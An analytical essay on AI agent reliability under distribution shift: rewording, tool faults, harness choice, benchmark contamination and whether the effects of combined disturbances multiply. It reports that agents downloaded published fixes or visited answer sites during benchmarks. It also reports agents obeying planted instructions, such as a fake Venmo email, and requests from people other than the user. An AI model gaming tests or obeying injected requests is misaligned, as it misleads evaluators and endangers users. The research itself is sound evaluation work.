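Even an agent with clear instructions can fail when something around it changes. A customer may phrase a routine request in an unusual way, an airline may rename a field in its database, or a tool may stop responding. These are cases of distribution shift, in which the inputs, tools or surroundings differ from those in the agent's training or tests. In a Princeton study of 15 models, rewording requests lowered success rates by about 14% on average, compared with about 3% for technical faults. The larger effect of rewording is surprising, but it depends heavily on how the researchers produced the faults.

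The table shows how tests produce the main kinds of change.

| Change | How a test produces it | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | A language model paraphrases the request | The task and its correct answer |
| New tools or data formats | Software renames fields or rewrites dates on their way to the agent | The information, and what the tools can do |
| Faults | Software replaces some tool results with errors, or with incomplete or wrong data | The request and the correct answer |
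| Unfamiliar task | Researchers write new tasks, or rewrite the materials of old ones | The skills needed and, ideally, the difficulty |

### Testing one change at a time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton group, tests models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web searches, files or code, and only exact answers count as correct. The airline part of τ-bench simulates customers who want to book, change or cancel flights, and checks the final state of the database. The researchers kept 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They had agents attempt each task five times under normal conditions, then tested three changes to those conditions separately.

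For rewording, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a casual user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

Software between the agent and its tools changed the environment by altering the format of the data. In one τ-bench example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. The software also renamed the tools' inputs, then translated the agent's calls back, so the database worked as before. On GAIA, it reformatted the tools' output and made small changes to the question, such as writing a date out in words.

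To introduce faults, the software interrupted each call with a probability of 20%. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections made up 90% of the interruptions. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty results.

Each change has its own robustness score:

R = min(accuracy after the change / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent with a score of 0.9 keeps 90% of its normal success rate. The study's overall robustness score is the average of the three scores. The next table uses current scores from the group's public dashboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks.

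| Change | Mean, 15 agents | Lowest agent | Mean, five most accurate agents | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Rewording | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Rewording did the most harm to 13 of the 15 agents. GPT-5.5, one of the newest models on the dashboard, is an exception. In Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, rewording did not lower its success rate, but changed formats lowered it from 79.5% to about 73%. That drop is fewer than two tasks out of 26, so it could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's rewording score averages 0.95 across τ-bench and GAIA, which implies a score of about 0.90 on GAIA.

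Rewording also hurt several other models' performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The Princeton group's explanation is that a customer service agent has few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading often does no damage. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, and every later step builds on the results.

### Why rewording can cost more than a fault

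The software interrupted 20% of calls, but only about 2% reached the agent as lasting faults. After each interruption, the software made up to three attempts to recover the call, which had success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases. In a run with ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of meeting at least one lasting fault.

Rewording, by contrast, affected every run in its test. If agents made ten calls per run and the 3% average loss came entirely from runs with a lasting fault, those runs would have lost about 16% of their successes, slightly more than agents lost to rewording.

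Most of the faults were also easy to recognise. A timeout shows that the call failed, so the agent can try again or use another tool. None of the faults replaced a correct value with a plausible wrong one, such as yesterday's fare, which would have given the agent no reason to try again. The false tool descriptions in *AgentPerturb* were hard to notice because they, too, were plausible.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task. In one of the study's examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A paraphrase changes this to the population of Paris according to "recent census data", which gives away part of the answer and no longer clearly specifies the latest figure. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but they describe filtering out only very short versions.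 When a paraphrase loses a detail, the request is underspecified, and GAIA's exact-match grading then penalises answers based on a reasonable reading.

The study is still good evidence that casual wording causes failures, at least on open-ended questions, but weak evidence that agents cope better with faults, because the faults it tested were rare and mostly obvious. The Princeton group notes that it did not test many of the environmental changes agents meet in use, such as a new version of a tool's interface or a reorganised database.

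### From robustness scores to multipliers

A robustness score compares success rates, while a multiplier in human reliability analysis compares failure rates. If A is the normal accuracy, then

multiplier = (1 − R × A) / (1 − A)

The same score can therefore correspond to different multipliers. Two agents on the dashboard both score 0.90 for rewording. One normally succeeds 80.0% of the time, so its failure rate would rise from 20.0% to 28.0%, a multiplier of 1.4. The other normally succeeds 27.9% of the time, so its failure rate would rise from 72.1% to 74.9%, a multiplier of 1.04. These figures are approximate because the scores are averages over two benchmarks.

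Capping the score at 1 also makes random variation look like harm. If chance gives the ratio a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent that is unaffected by a change will score about 0.98 on average, because any result above 1 is counted as 1 while results below 1 still lower the average. This could explain part of the small loss from faults and changed formats, but the loss from rewording is too large to explain this way.

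### New tasks and remembered ones

The effect of an unfamiliar task is harder to measure, because it is often unclear which tasks are new to a model. A benchmark is contaminated if its answers reach the agent through the training data or during the test. Contamination raises scores on old benchmarks and can make new tasks look harder than they are.

Agents with internet access sometimes look up the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems whose solutions are public. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access. The Princeton group also found agents going straight to websites that list the answers to GAIA. Holistic Agent Leaderboard now blocks the common answer sites, and the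 group removed the correct answers from input files that the agents could read.

Cutting off internet access does not remove what a model memorised in training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for memorisation by altering the code in SWE-bench Verified without changing what it does. One version changes the order in which the agent meets the definitions, and another rewrites the code around the bug. The bug stays the same, so an agent that can work out a fix from the code it is given should still be able to do so, but memorised text will help it less.

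Rewritten code may be harder to read, however, so a lower score on it does not prove memorisation. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) uses changes such as double negatives and conditions that are always true. In one case, Claude Opus spent extra time working out what the convoluted conditions meant. In another, a MiniMax model avoided the rewritten files and looked for information elsewhere. Either reaction could lower a success rate even if the model had never seen the original code.

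Researchers could separate the two effects by making the same kinds of changes to problems published after the model's training. Suppose rewriting lowers success from 80% to 60% on old problems and from 55% to 45% on new ones. The model can't have memorised the new problems, so the 10-point drop on them estimates the added difficulty. The further 10 points lost on the old problems would then estimate the effect of memorisation. This works only if rewriting adds the same difficulty to both sets.

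Workspaces can also change while an agent is working. *SWE-Shift* (2026) saves the state of an unfinished coding run and continues it twice, once as it was and once with a change that affects the task, so differences in the earlier work can't explain the results. Across 17 coding systems, agents that succeeded without the change often failed with it. They had trouble recovering from the change, preserving work that was still valid and using evidence correctly. A task's original tests can miss these failures. Memorisation could still explain some of the gap, since a remembered solution is more useful when nothing has changed.

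### The harness as a condition

A model's harness is part of its environment. Moving the model to another harness changes its standing instructions, its tools and the way it receives their results, but not its parameters. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this change on 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or choosing a restaurant, in workspaces with outdated and conflicting files. The first results, announced in November in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), cover 12 models in five harnesses. The December version covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts.

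In December, the median gap between a model's pass rates in its best and worst harnesses was 8.3 percentage points among the 18 models that ran in all five. In November, it was 6.2 points among the 11 models that did so. Each pass rate comes from 900 attempts, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of no more than about four points across five identical harnesses.

The choice of model mattered much more overall than the choice of harness, with a median gap of 47.9 points between the best and worst models in the same harness. But among the five highest-scoring models, the gap between models was 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6. The first comparison includes some weak models, and the second uses models chosen for their high scores, so neither shows whether the model or the harness matters more in general. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models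 and four harnesses across many benchmarks, and finds that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

Averaged across models, pass rates ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7% between harnesses, and the averages for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were almost identical. But the table shows that switching between these two had large and opposite effects on some models.

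| Model | Failure rate in Codex | Failure rate in Claude Code | Multiplier for probability | Multiplier for odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.4% | 46.8% | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.3% | 44.6% | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 40.0% | 37.0% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 89.6% | 75.9% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 80.4% | 64.6% | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Averaging over all 18 models would give the switch a multiplier of 1.00, which would be wrong for every model in the table. The effect of the harness depends on the model, and this interaction remains when probabilities are converted to odds.

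All five OpenAI models had their lowest scores in Claude Code. One possible reason is unfamiliar tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the same kind of move affected base models far less. Another possible reason is technical compatibility, because Claude Code can need a translation layer to reach other companies' models. But models don't always do best in their maker's harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.3% in Hermes, an independent harness, and 63.0% in Claude Code.

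Koc and colleagues did not rerun the whole comparison, so day-to-day changes in the services could account for some of the differences. Koc also works for the OpenClaw Foundation, which makes one of the five harnesses, though OpenClaw came only third on average. The grading adds uncertainty because GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks and was one of the models tested. Its grades matched those of human annotators on 89.9% of a sample of individual requirements.

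Agents also had to meet every requirement to pass, which raises the failure rates. On one task, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but 518 attempts failed only because the agent did not name the files that supported the choice. A harness that encourages short answers could cause many such failures without making the model any worse at finding restaurants.

Liu and Han reran their comparison, which covered seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool. On 45 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome when the harness was switched, and the same share changed when the same harness was run again. On a set of 445 tasks, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent averaged 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

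Some models were exceptions. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Its replies sometimes reached the output limit, and OpenCode did not continue them. On the difficult tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, over two runs of each. With only 45 difficult tasks, a test detects a difference of a dozen points about half the time, so smaller effects could easily have been missed.

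Other comparisons have found larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Some gaps arise because the harness is poorly connected to the benchmark. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator could mistakenly attribute that difference to the model's difficulty with unfamiliar tools.

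### Unfamiliarity without a zero point

HEART's largest multiplier, 17, is for unfamiliarity. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 4.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in Liu and Han's comparison and 54.4% of its attempts on ShellBench. The failure rate was about 11 times higher on ShellBench, which is new, than on SWE-bench Verified, which is old and public, but this ratio may not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

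That ratio does not measure unfamiliarity. The benchmarks involve different work, and ShellBench has stricter grading. Liu and Han set the model's reasoning effort to high, while the ShellBench figure averages three levels of effort. Reviewers also used Opus 5.5's attempts to judge whether the ShellBench tasks were difficult enough. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

Even with a better comparison, HEART's multiplier of 17 would rarely suit an agent, because it gives a probability above 1 whenever the nominal error probability exceeds 5.9%. Most of the agents in the Princeton study fail far more often than that on ordinary tasks. Multiplying the odds by 17 instead would turn a failure rate of 20% into 81%, which is a valid probability, but nobody has shown that 17 is the right multiplier for agents, whether applied to probabilities or odds.

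The more basic problem is that rating unfamiliarity requires a baseline that counts as familiar. For a human operator, the analyst can set q, HEART's assessed proportion of effect, close to zero if the plant's records show that the crew has practised the task many times. This judgment is rough, but the records provide some basis for it.

Outside analysts usually don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't tell which tasks should have a q of zero. Even with the data, searching for exact copies of a task would not be enough, because the model might have learned from a translation of it, a discussion of its solution or hundreds of similar problems. Training might also have covered the task well but not the harness, or the harness but not the wording of the request.

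The zero point can also move when a company updates its model. Once researchers publish a benchmark, its tasks and solutions may enter the next version's training data, making the same tasks more familiar to the model. Operators also gain experience, but a plant can record when this happens.

Suppose a model fails 40% of the tasks in a new benchmark, and its successor, trained after the benchmark was published, fails 10%. The fourfold improvement could come from greater skill, familiarity with the tasks, or both. If the successor fails 20% of a fresh set of equally difficult tasks, greater skill halved the failure rate and familiarity halved it again. Unfamiliarity then has a multiplier of 2 for the successor, relative to the published tasks. Testing the next version will require another fresh set, because this one may be in its training data.

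## Do the effects of several conditions multiply in agents?

On the evidence so far, the effects of several conditions usually do not multiply in agents. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models under four adverse conditions at once, and every model failed less often than any form of multiplication predicts. Multiplying probabilities, odds or hazards gives different predictions, so a researcher has to choose among them before testing whether effects multiply.

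Suppose an agent fails 10% of tasks normally, 30% under condition A and 40% under condition B. Five rules give these failure rates when both conditions are present:

| Rule | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent added causes | 1 − 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) × (0.6/0.9) | 53% |
| Added probabilities | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 | 60% |
| Multiplied odds | 0.111 × 3.86 × 6 = odds of 2.57 | 72% |
| Multiplied hazards | 0.105 × 3.39 × 4.85 = 1.73, then 1 − e^(−1.73) | 82% |
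| Multiplied probabilities | 0.1 × 3 × 4 | 120% |

The rule for independent causes assumes that each condition adds a new way to fail without affecting the existing ones. If the agent keeps 78% of its normal successes under condition A and 67% under condition B, then by this rule it keeps 52% under both.

The hazard rule uses the cumulative hazard, −ln(probability of success). For a task made of many small steps, this is close to the sum of the hazards at each step. The cumulative hazard is 0.105 normally, 0.357 under A and 0.511 under B. Under the hazard rule, each condition multiplies the cumulative hazard, whereas an independent cause of failure would add to it.

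### Interactions that disappear on another scale

If the agent in this example failed 72% of tasks under both conditions, the conditions would not interact on the odds scale but would interact under each of the other four rules. Busemeyer and Jones (1983), in *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules*, examined the same problem in psychology, where some theories hold that performance is ability times motivation. Suppose performance is really the sum of the two, but every test reports the exponential of what it measures. The performance score will then equal the ability score times the motivation score, because e^(A+M) equals e^A × e^M. Taking logarithms can likewise turn a product into a sum.

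Psychologists often test whether effects multiply by checking whether a product term improves a regression. Busemeyer and Jones concluded that this test can't give a definite answer unless the researcher knows how the measurements relate to what they measure. A company knows what its agent's failure rate means, but it doesn't know whether the underlying causes act on probabilities, odds or hazards. A significant interaction in a logistic regression shows only that the conditions' effects on the odds don't multiply.

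Some interactions remain on every scale that keeps failure rates in order. Suppose condition B raises the failure rate from 10% to 40% on its own, but lowers it from 70% to 50% when A is present. On any such scale, B is harmful in the first case and helpful in the second, so no single multiplier can describe its effect. Switching harnesses has this kind of effect when it helps one model and hurts another.

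### From single steps to whole tasks

A condition that doubles the error rate at each step doesn't usually double the task's failure rate. Suppose every step has to go right, errors are independent, and a condition raises the error rate per step from 1% to 2%.

| | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task failures at 1% per step | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Task failures at 2% per step | 9.6% | 86.7% |
| Multiplier for probability | 1.96 | 1.37 |
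| Multiplier for odds | 2.06 | 3.78 |
| Multiplier for cumulative hazard | 2.01 | 2.01 |

On longer tasks, the condition multiplies the probability of failure by less, because the failure rate approaches 100%, but it multiplies the odds of failure by more. The cumulative hazard over H steps is −H × ln(0.99) without the condition and −H × ln(0.98) with it. The ratio of the two doesn't depend on H, so the condition roughly doubles the hazard at any task length.

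A second condition that also doubles the error rate per step raises it to 4%, so the two effects multiply exactly at each step. Over 5 steps, multiplying the task-level probabilities predicts 18.8% failures, close to the true 18.5%. Over 100 steps, it predicts 119%, when the true rate is 98%. A researcher who looked only at the long tasks would conclude that the effects don't multiply, even though they do at each step.

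A multiplier measured on short tasks will therefore carry over to long ones only if it applies to the hazard and the error can happen at any step. An agent can misread the initial request only once, for example, so a condition that makes this twice as likely has the same effect however many steps follow.

### Experiments that combine conditions

Gupta (2026) designed *ReliabilityBench* to measure how repetition, rewording and tool faults combine. Agents attempted 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran each task twice for every combination of three levels of rewording, two kinds of agent, and faults present or absent, which makes 480 runs per model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.88% with the original wording to 88.12% with the heaviest rewording tested, and Gupta reports 84.0% for that rewording combined with faults.

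We can't use these figures to test any of the five rules, because the effect of faults alone is unclear. Gupta reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 and 10.0 points for the two kinds of agent. These drops are the same as those for rewording, which suggests a mix-up. In a separate test with the same intensity of faults, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs, so faults could have lowered success by at most 3.75 points there. The 84.0% is also odd, since it would mean 67.2 successes in the 80 runs at that setting.

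In Gupta's results, agents did about as well with a mixture of faults as they did on average with each fault alone. They succeeded in 96.25% of runs with the mixture, compared with 93.75% with only rate limits, 97.50% with only incomplete responses and 98.75% with only timeouts, which average 96.67%. Gupta suggests that different faults partly cancel each other, because agents did better with the mixture than with rate limits alone. But the mixture replaced some of the rate limits with milder faults, and the difference is only two runs out of 80.

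Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) provide more usable numbers in *ToolRobustBench*. They tested seven models on single tool calls under altered conditions, such as tools that are easy to confuse, a request that contradicts itself, or a result with competing answers. They then tested five pairs of conditions at two levels of severity. The models failed 2.1% of unaltered calls on average. The next table applies three of the rules to the average failure rates.

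| Severity | Harder condition alone | Milder condition alone | Independent causes | Added probabilities | Multiplied odds | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38% | 11% | 44% | 47% | 78% | 55% |
| Heavy | 71% | 28% | 78% | 97% | 98% | 80% |

At heavy severity, the measured rate was almost exactly what we would expect if the causes were independent. At medium severity, the pairs of conditions did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but much less than we would expect from multiplying their odds. Multiplying probabilities gives a rate of over 200% at medium severity and over 900% at heavy severity.

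Zheng and colleagues conclude that the conditions interact, because pairs usually did more harm than the harder condition alone. All five rules predict this, so it is not evidence of an interaction. The excess at medium severity is better evidence. The worst pairs combined competing answers in the result with either similar tools or a contradictory request. This makes sense, because an agent that is unsure what the user wants has little basis for choosing between two answers.

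The averages may understate how much pairs of conditions can reduce success, because Zheng and colleagues left out combinations on which success was close to zero. Each model also had only 16 attempts at each pair and severity, far too few to tell which rule fits a single model. Distinguishing 60% from 72% in the opening example would take roughly 400 runs in each of the four cells, and the difference would still be only a little over two standard errors.

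### Four disturbances at once

Lia and Dipta's experiment is much larger, with 618 tasks in a simulated set of apps for email, texts, payments and shopping. In one task, the agent has to change the user's Venmo password. The researchers ran each task undisturbed, then with each of up to four disturbances alone, then with all of them together:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, such as a different password.
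- A record contains a planted instruction, such as a fake email from Venmo asking for the new password.
- Someone asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't involve, such as texting them the password.
- An action returns an error that doesn't say whether it went through, so repeating it might pay someone twice.

The correct outcome was the same in every version. The average failure rate rose from 30.5% to 68.7% when all the disturbances were present. If the causes of failure were independent, the expected rate would be 78.6%. The table compares the five rules for six models.

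| Model | Undisturbed | All, measured | Independent causes | Added probabilities | Multiplied odds | Multiplied hazards | Multiplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3% | 44% | 76% | 101% | 98% | 100% | 1,551% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 28% | 52% | 59% | 72% | 83% | 125% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 71% | 86% | 133% | 100% | 100% | 3,105% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 62% | 68% | 80% | 82% | 92% | 152% |
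| GLM-5 | 34% | 77% | 80% | 100% | 89% | 96% | 159% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 67% | 86% | 86% | 91% | 87% | 89% | 94% |

When conditions are harmful, the rule that assumes independent causes always predicts the lowest failure rate of the five, and all 16 models failed less often than it predicted. The rules come closest to the observed failure rates for weak models, which already fail so often that extra disturbances can add few failures.

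One likely reason for the shortfall is that the disturbances often break the same tasks, as Lia and Dipta suggest. Averaging over tasks can then hide multiplication that is present in each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time, and that each of two conditions multiplies the odds of failure by 6. The fragile tasks then fail 60% of the time under either condition alone and 90% under both. Averaged over all tasks, the failure rates are 10% normally, 30% under either condition alone and 45% under both. Multiplying the odds ratios calculated from those averages would predict a 62% failure rate under both conditions.

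Combined disturbances can also cause new failures. About 19% of the types of failure seen in runs with every disturbance did not occur in the matching runs with only one disturbance. That figure is probably too high as a measure of interaction, because agents vary from run to run and a failure can be absent by chance. The overlap more than offset any new failures.

The separate effects also differ greatly between models. The request from someone other than the user multiplied the odds of failure by 34 for Claude Fable 5.1 and by 1.4 for Qwen3.5 122B. With every disturbance present, the request reached Fable in 96% of runs and Qwen in 54%. HEART's proportion of effect, q, could represent this difference, but an analyst would have to set it separately for each model. Better models would get higher values because they read more of their messages.

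Lia and Dipta did not test pairs of disturbances, so their results don't show which ones overlap or interact. Testing all 16 combinations would be expensive but feasible. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tests all 64 combinations of four features of an agent's setting, including its persona and whether it can see what other agents do, across eight models and 84,540 runs. It measures whether an agent takes a reward early, as in the marshmallow test for children, so it isn't directly about failing at work.

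### Length combined with other conditions

Several studies of long inputs and long tasks also varied another factor. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text lowered accuracy mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty. A constant multiplier on the odds of failure would produce much the same pattern, so this result is not clear evidence of an interaction. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.6 raises a failure rate from 2% to 3%, from 50% to 62%, or from 80% to 86%.

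Their two main benchmarks don't show a consistent interaction on the odds scale either. The olympiad problems were harder than the science questions for all five models. Adding Shakespeare's plays multiplied Gemma's odds of failure by more on the olympiad problems (1.3) than on the science questions (1.1), while the opposite was true of gpt-oss-120b. The researchers also tested the plays with and without a prompt demanding maximum effort. On the olympiad problems, the prompt lowered the plays' odds multiplier from 1.3 to 1.2 for Gemma and raised it from 1.6 to 1.8 for gpt-oss-120b. With 400 problems, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

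Mittal's comparison of ways to present a task gives one result for multiplication and one against. When all the operations arrived in a single turn, success was lower than in the normal version but declined at almost the same rate as operations were added. The log odds of success fell by 0.40 and 0.44 with each doubling of the number of operations, a difference well within chance. The effects of single-turn presentation and of adding operations therefore come close to multiplying on the odds scale.

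Shortening the history gave a slope of −0.69, clearly different from −0.44. The difference is 0.25 per doubling, so over the four doublings from 2 to 32 operations, the odds multiplier for a shortened history grows by a factor of e^(4 × 0.25), or about 2.7. A single multiplier would therefore be wrong at most lengths. Using hazards instead of odds might fix this. If shortening the history doubled the error rate per operation from 5% to 10%, the odds multiplier would rise from 2.2 at 2 operations to 6.8 at 32, while the hazard multiplier stayed constant. Mittal's slopes alone can't show whether this happened.

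In Khanal and colleagues' results, the effect of task length depends on the domain. Agents left 10% of software work and 26% of document work undone on the shortest tasks, and 56% and 29% on the longest. If these shares are treated as failure rates, going from the shortest to the longest tasks multiplied the odds of failure by about 11 for software and 1.2 for documents. No change of scale can remove this interaction, because the order of the two domains reversed. But measuring length in tool calls instead of human time might remove much of it, because long document tasks need few calls.

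The choice of categories also matters in *AgentPerturb*. Xu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of alteration. Many did similar damage on APEX-Agents, but on Toolathlon most of the damage came from missing information in the user's request. A model with one multiplier for altered requests and another for missing information would attribute some of that damage to other alterations, so it would predict too much harm from missing information in the agent's notes, for example.

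### Sudden collapse

An agent may do well until it reaches a limit and then fail almost every time. Suppose a task needs 6,000 tokens, the harness allows 10,000, and two conditions each add 3,000 tokens of work. Neither condition causes a failure alone, so each has a multiplier of 1. The product of the multipliers is also 1 on any scale, which would mean no increase in failures, but together the conditions raise the total to 12,000 tokens and the agent always fails.

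Qwen2.5-72B's results in Mittal's chain task show a similar drop. It had a perfect record on chains of two and four links, which gave no indication that going from eight links to 16 would multiply its odds of failure by about 45.

The best defence of multiplication here is that real workloads mix tasks with different limits. Call the amount of extra work a task can absorb its slack. If slack follows a logistic distribution across tasks, and each condition uses up a fixed amount, then

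log(odds of failure) = (total slack used − average slack) / s

where s describes how widely slack varies. Each condition adds a fixed amount to the right-hand side and so multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Odds can therefore work well for a varied workload even if every task in it has a sharp limit. They will not work for an agent that does the same job all day.

### One condition that makes the others irrelevant

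An agent that lacks permission to issue refunds will fail to issue one whether its instructions are clear or vague. Multiplying failure probabilities describes this case badly because it either produces a probability above 1 or treats certain failure as one more large multiplier.

SPAR-H would not need its special rule for inadequate time, which makes failure certain, if it combined effects on a different scale. Under the rule for independent causes, the analyst multiplies the shares of success that remain under each condition, so if one share is zero, overall failure is certain. Multiplying the odds of failure also works, because certain failure has infinite odds. The need for a special rule is probably the easiest of the four problems to fix.

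Conditions that partly overlap are harder to handle because one can hide the effect of another. For example, a failed tool call can end a run before the agent reaches a misleading email, so the email looks less harmful than it is. Lia and Dipta address this by recording whether each message reached the agent. With every disturbance present, agents obeyed the request from someone other than the user in 37% of all runs, but in 46% of the runs where they had read it. The second figure is better for predicting what happens once an agent reads such a message, although the runs where agents read it may involve different kinds of task from the rest.

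### Conditions that offset or reverse each other

Four of the 16 models Lia and Dipta tested failed less often with all the disturbances together than with the worst one alone. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 54.4% of tasks when someone other than the user asked for a change, and 44.0% when the other disturbances were also present. The failure rate fell from 64.6% to 54.2% for Claude Opus 5 and from 34.8% to 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It fell by only 2.6 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which could be chance.

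Overlap between tasks can't explain this. If each disturbance either harmed a task or had no effect on it, adding more could never lower the failure rate. Fable obeyed the other person's request in 36% of runs when every disturbance was present. That request alone had lowered its success rate by 51 points, so Fable seems to have obeyed less often when there were other odd messages. Perhaps several strange requests look more suspicious than one, but the experiment did not test this.

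Changing the scale doesn't help here. The request to use another app raised Fable's failure rate from 3% to 47% on its own, so the other disturbances are almost certainly harmful when nobody asks for a change to the task. If they reduce failures when someone does ask for a change, their effect changes direction.

Other reports of offsetting are weaker. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five harness components with Llama 3.1 8B and repeats 16 of them ten times. With tool use alone, the agent scored 0.233 for how well its answers matched the correct ones. Adding either of two other components lowered the score, to 0.215 and 0.193 respectively, but adding both gave 0.220. Scores varied by about 0.04 between repeats, so this may be noise. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that disruptions can sometimes help an agent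 explore, but it averages only five episodes at each setting.

12 of the 16 models failed more often with all the disturbances together than with any one alone, which counts in favour of multiplying. When conditions offset each other, multiplying tends to predict too many failures, an error a cautious analyst may accept. A company that finds a strong offset or reversal can give that combination its own failure rate, much as Groth proposed treating particular combinations of human factors as error contexts.

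### Conditions that cause other conditions

Longer tasks usually produce longer contexts. Suppose doubling the number of steps doubles the cumulative hazard, and the longer context also raises the error rate at each step by half. In ordinary runs, doubling the task length would then multiply the hazard by 3. An analyst who applied a separate multiplier of 1.5 for the long context would get 4.5, counting the effect of context twice. The same double counting occurs with complexity and workload in human operators, and it happens on every scale.

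Multiplication can still give the right answer if the analyst estimates both effects together. In the example, the multiplier is 2 for the extra steps with the context held constant and 1.5 for the context, so the combined multiplier is 3. A regression can separate the two effects only if some runs have many steps and a short context, or few steps and a long one. Human reliability analysts can rarely arrange such combinations, but people testing agents can use a harness to create them.

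Separating the effects isn't simple, though, because shortening the context can also remove information the model needs, as it probably did in Mittal's test. Adding irrelevant text to a short task avoids that problem, but text such as Shakespeare's plays is not much like 50 old tool results. A company that only wants to predict failures on ordinary long tasks doesn't need to separate the effects. It can use the combined multiplier of 3 and leave out context length, as long as its harness keeps managing the context the same way.

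## Could a table of multipliers predict an agent's failures?

A table of multipliers could probably give rough predictions of how often an agent fails, if the agent and its tasks resemble those used to build the table. It could not support a claim that an agent fails only once in 10,000 tasks. The table would need a stable baseline, multipliers that carry over from one model to another, and many runs.

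### A stable baseline

A nominal error probability is specific to a model, harness, set of tasks and grading method. If any of these changes, the multipliers may change too. Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that its agent had failed every task with an Excel file because the harness lacked a software import. Suppose a fault like this makes 10% of runs fail, the overall failure rate is 20%, and vague requests raise it to 30%, a multiplier of 1.5. If the fault is independent of the other causes of failure, repairing it lowers the two rates to about 11% and 22%. The multiplier rises to 2.0, although vague requests cause no more failures than before.

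A chance error in the baseline also affects everything calculated from it. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested five older OpenAI models on 164 Python problems, using all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. For each of the eight prompts with all three additions, they predicted the result by adding the separate changes to the baseline. GPT-4o-mini fell short of all eight predictions, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. They call this shortfall super-additive degradation.

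The name is misleading, because six of those eight prompts did better than the plain one. Most of the additions helped on their own, but combining them helped less than the sum of their separate benefits. Some of the shortfall could also be due to noise. The prediction equals the sum of the three single-addition results minus twice the baseline, so if the baseline is 3 points too low by chance, all eight predictions are 6 points too high.

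o3-mini had an even stranger baseline, solving 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt and at least 77% with any addition to it. A table built on that baseline would give every addition, even a bare instruction to act as a developer, a failure-rate multiplier below 0.6.

### Do multipliers carry over between models?

The best evidence that they do comes from *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten simulated websites. It ran every task under normal conditions and six adverse ones, and scored agents by the share of checkpoints, such as reaching the right page, that they passed. The table counts missed checkpoints as failures and shows how much each adverse condition multiplies the odds of failure.

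| Condition | Lowest of eight models | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Distorted layout | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Actions that randomly fail | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Pop-up windows | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
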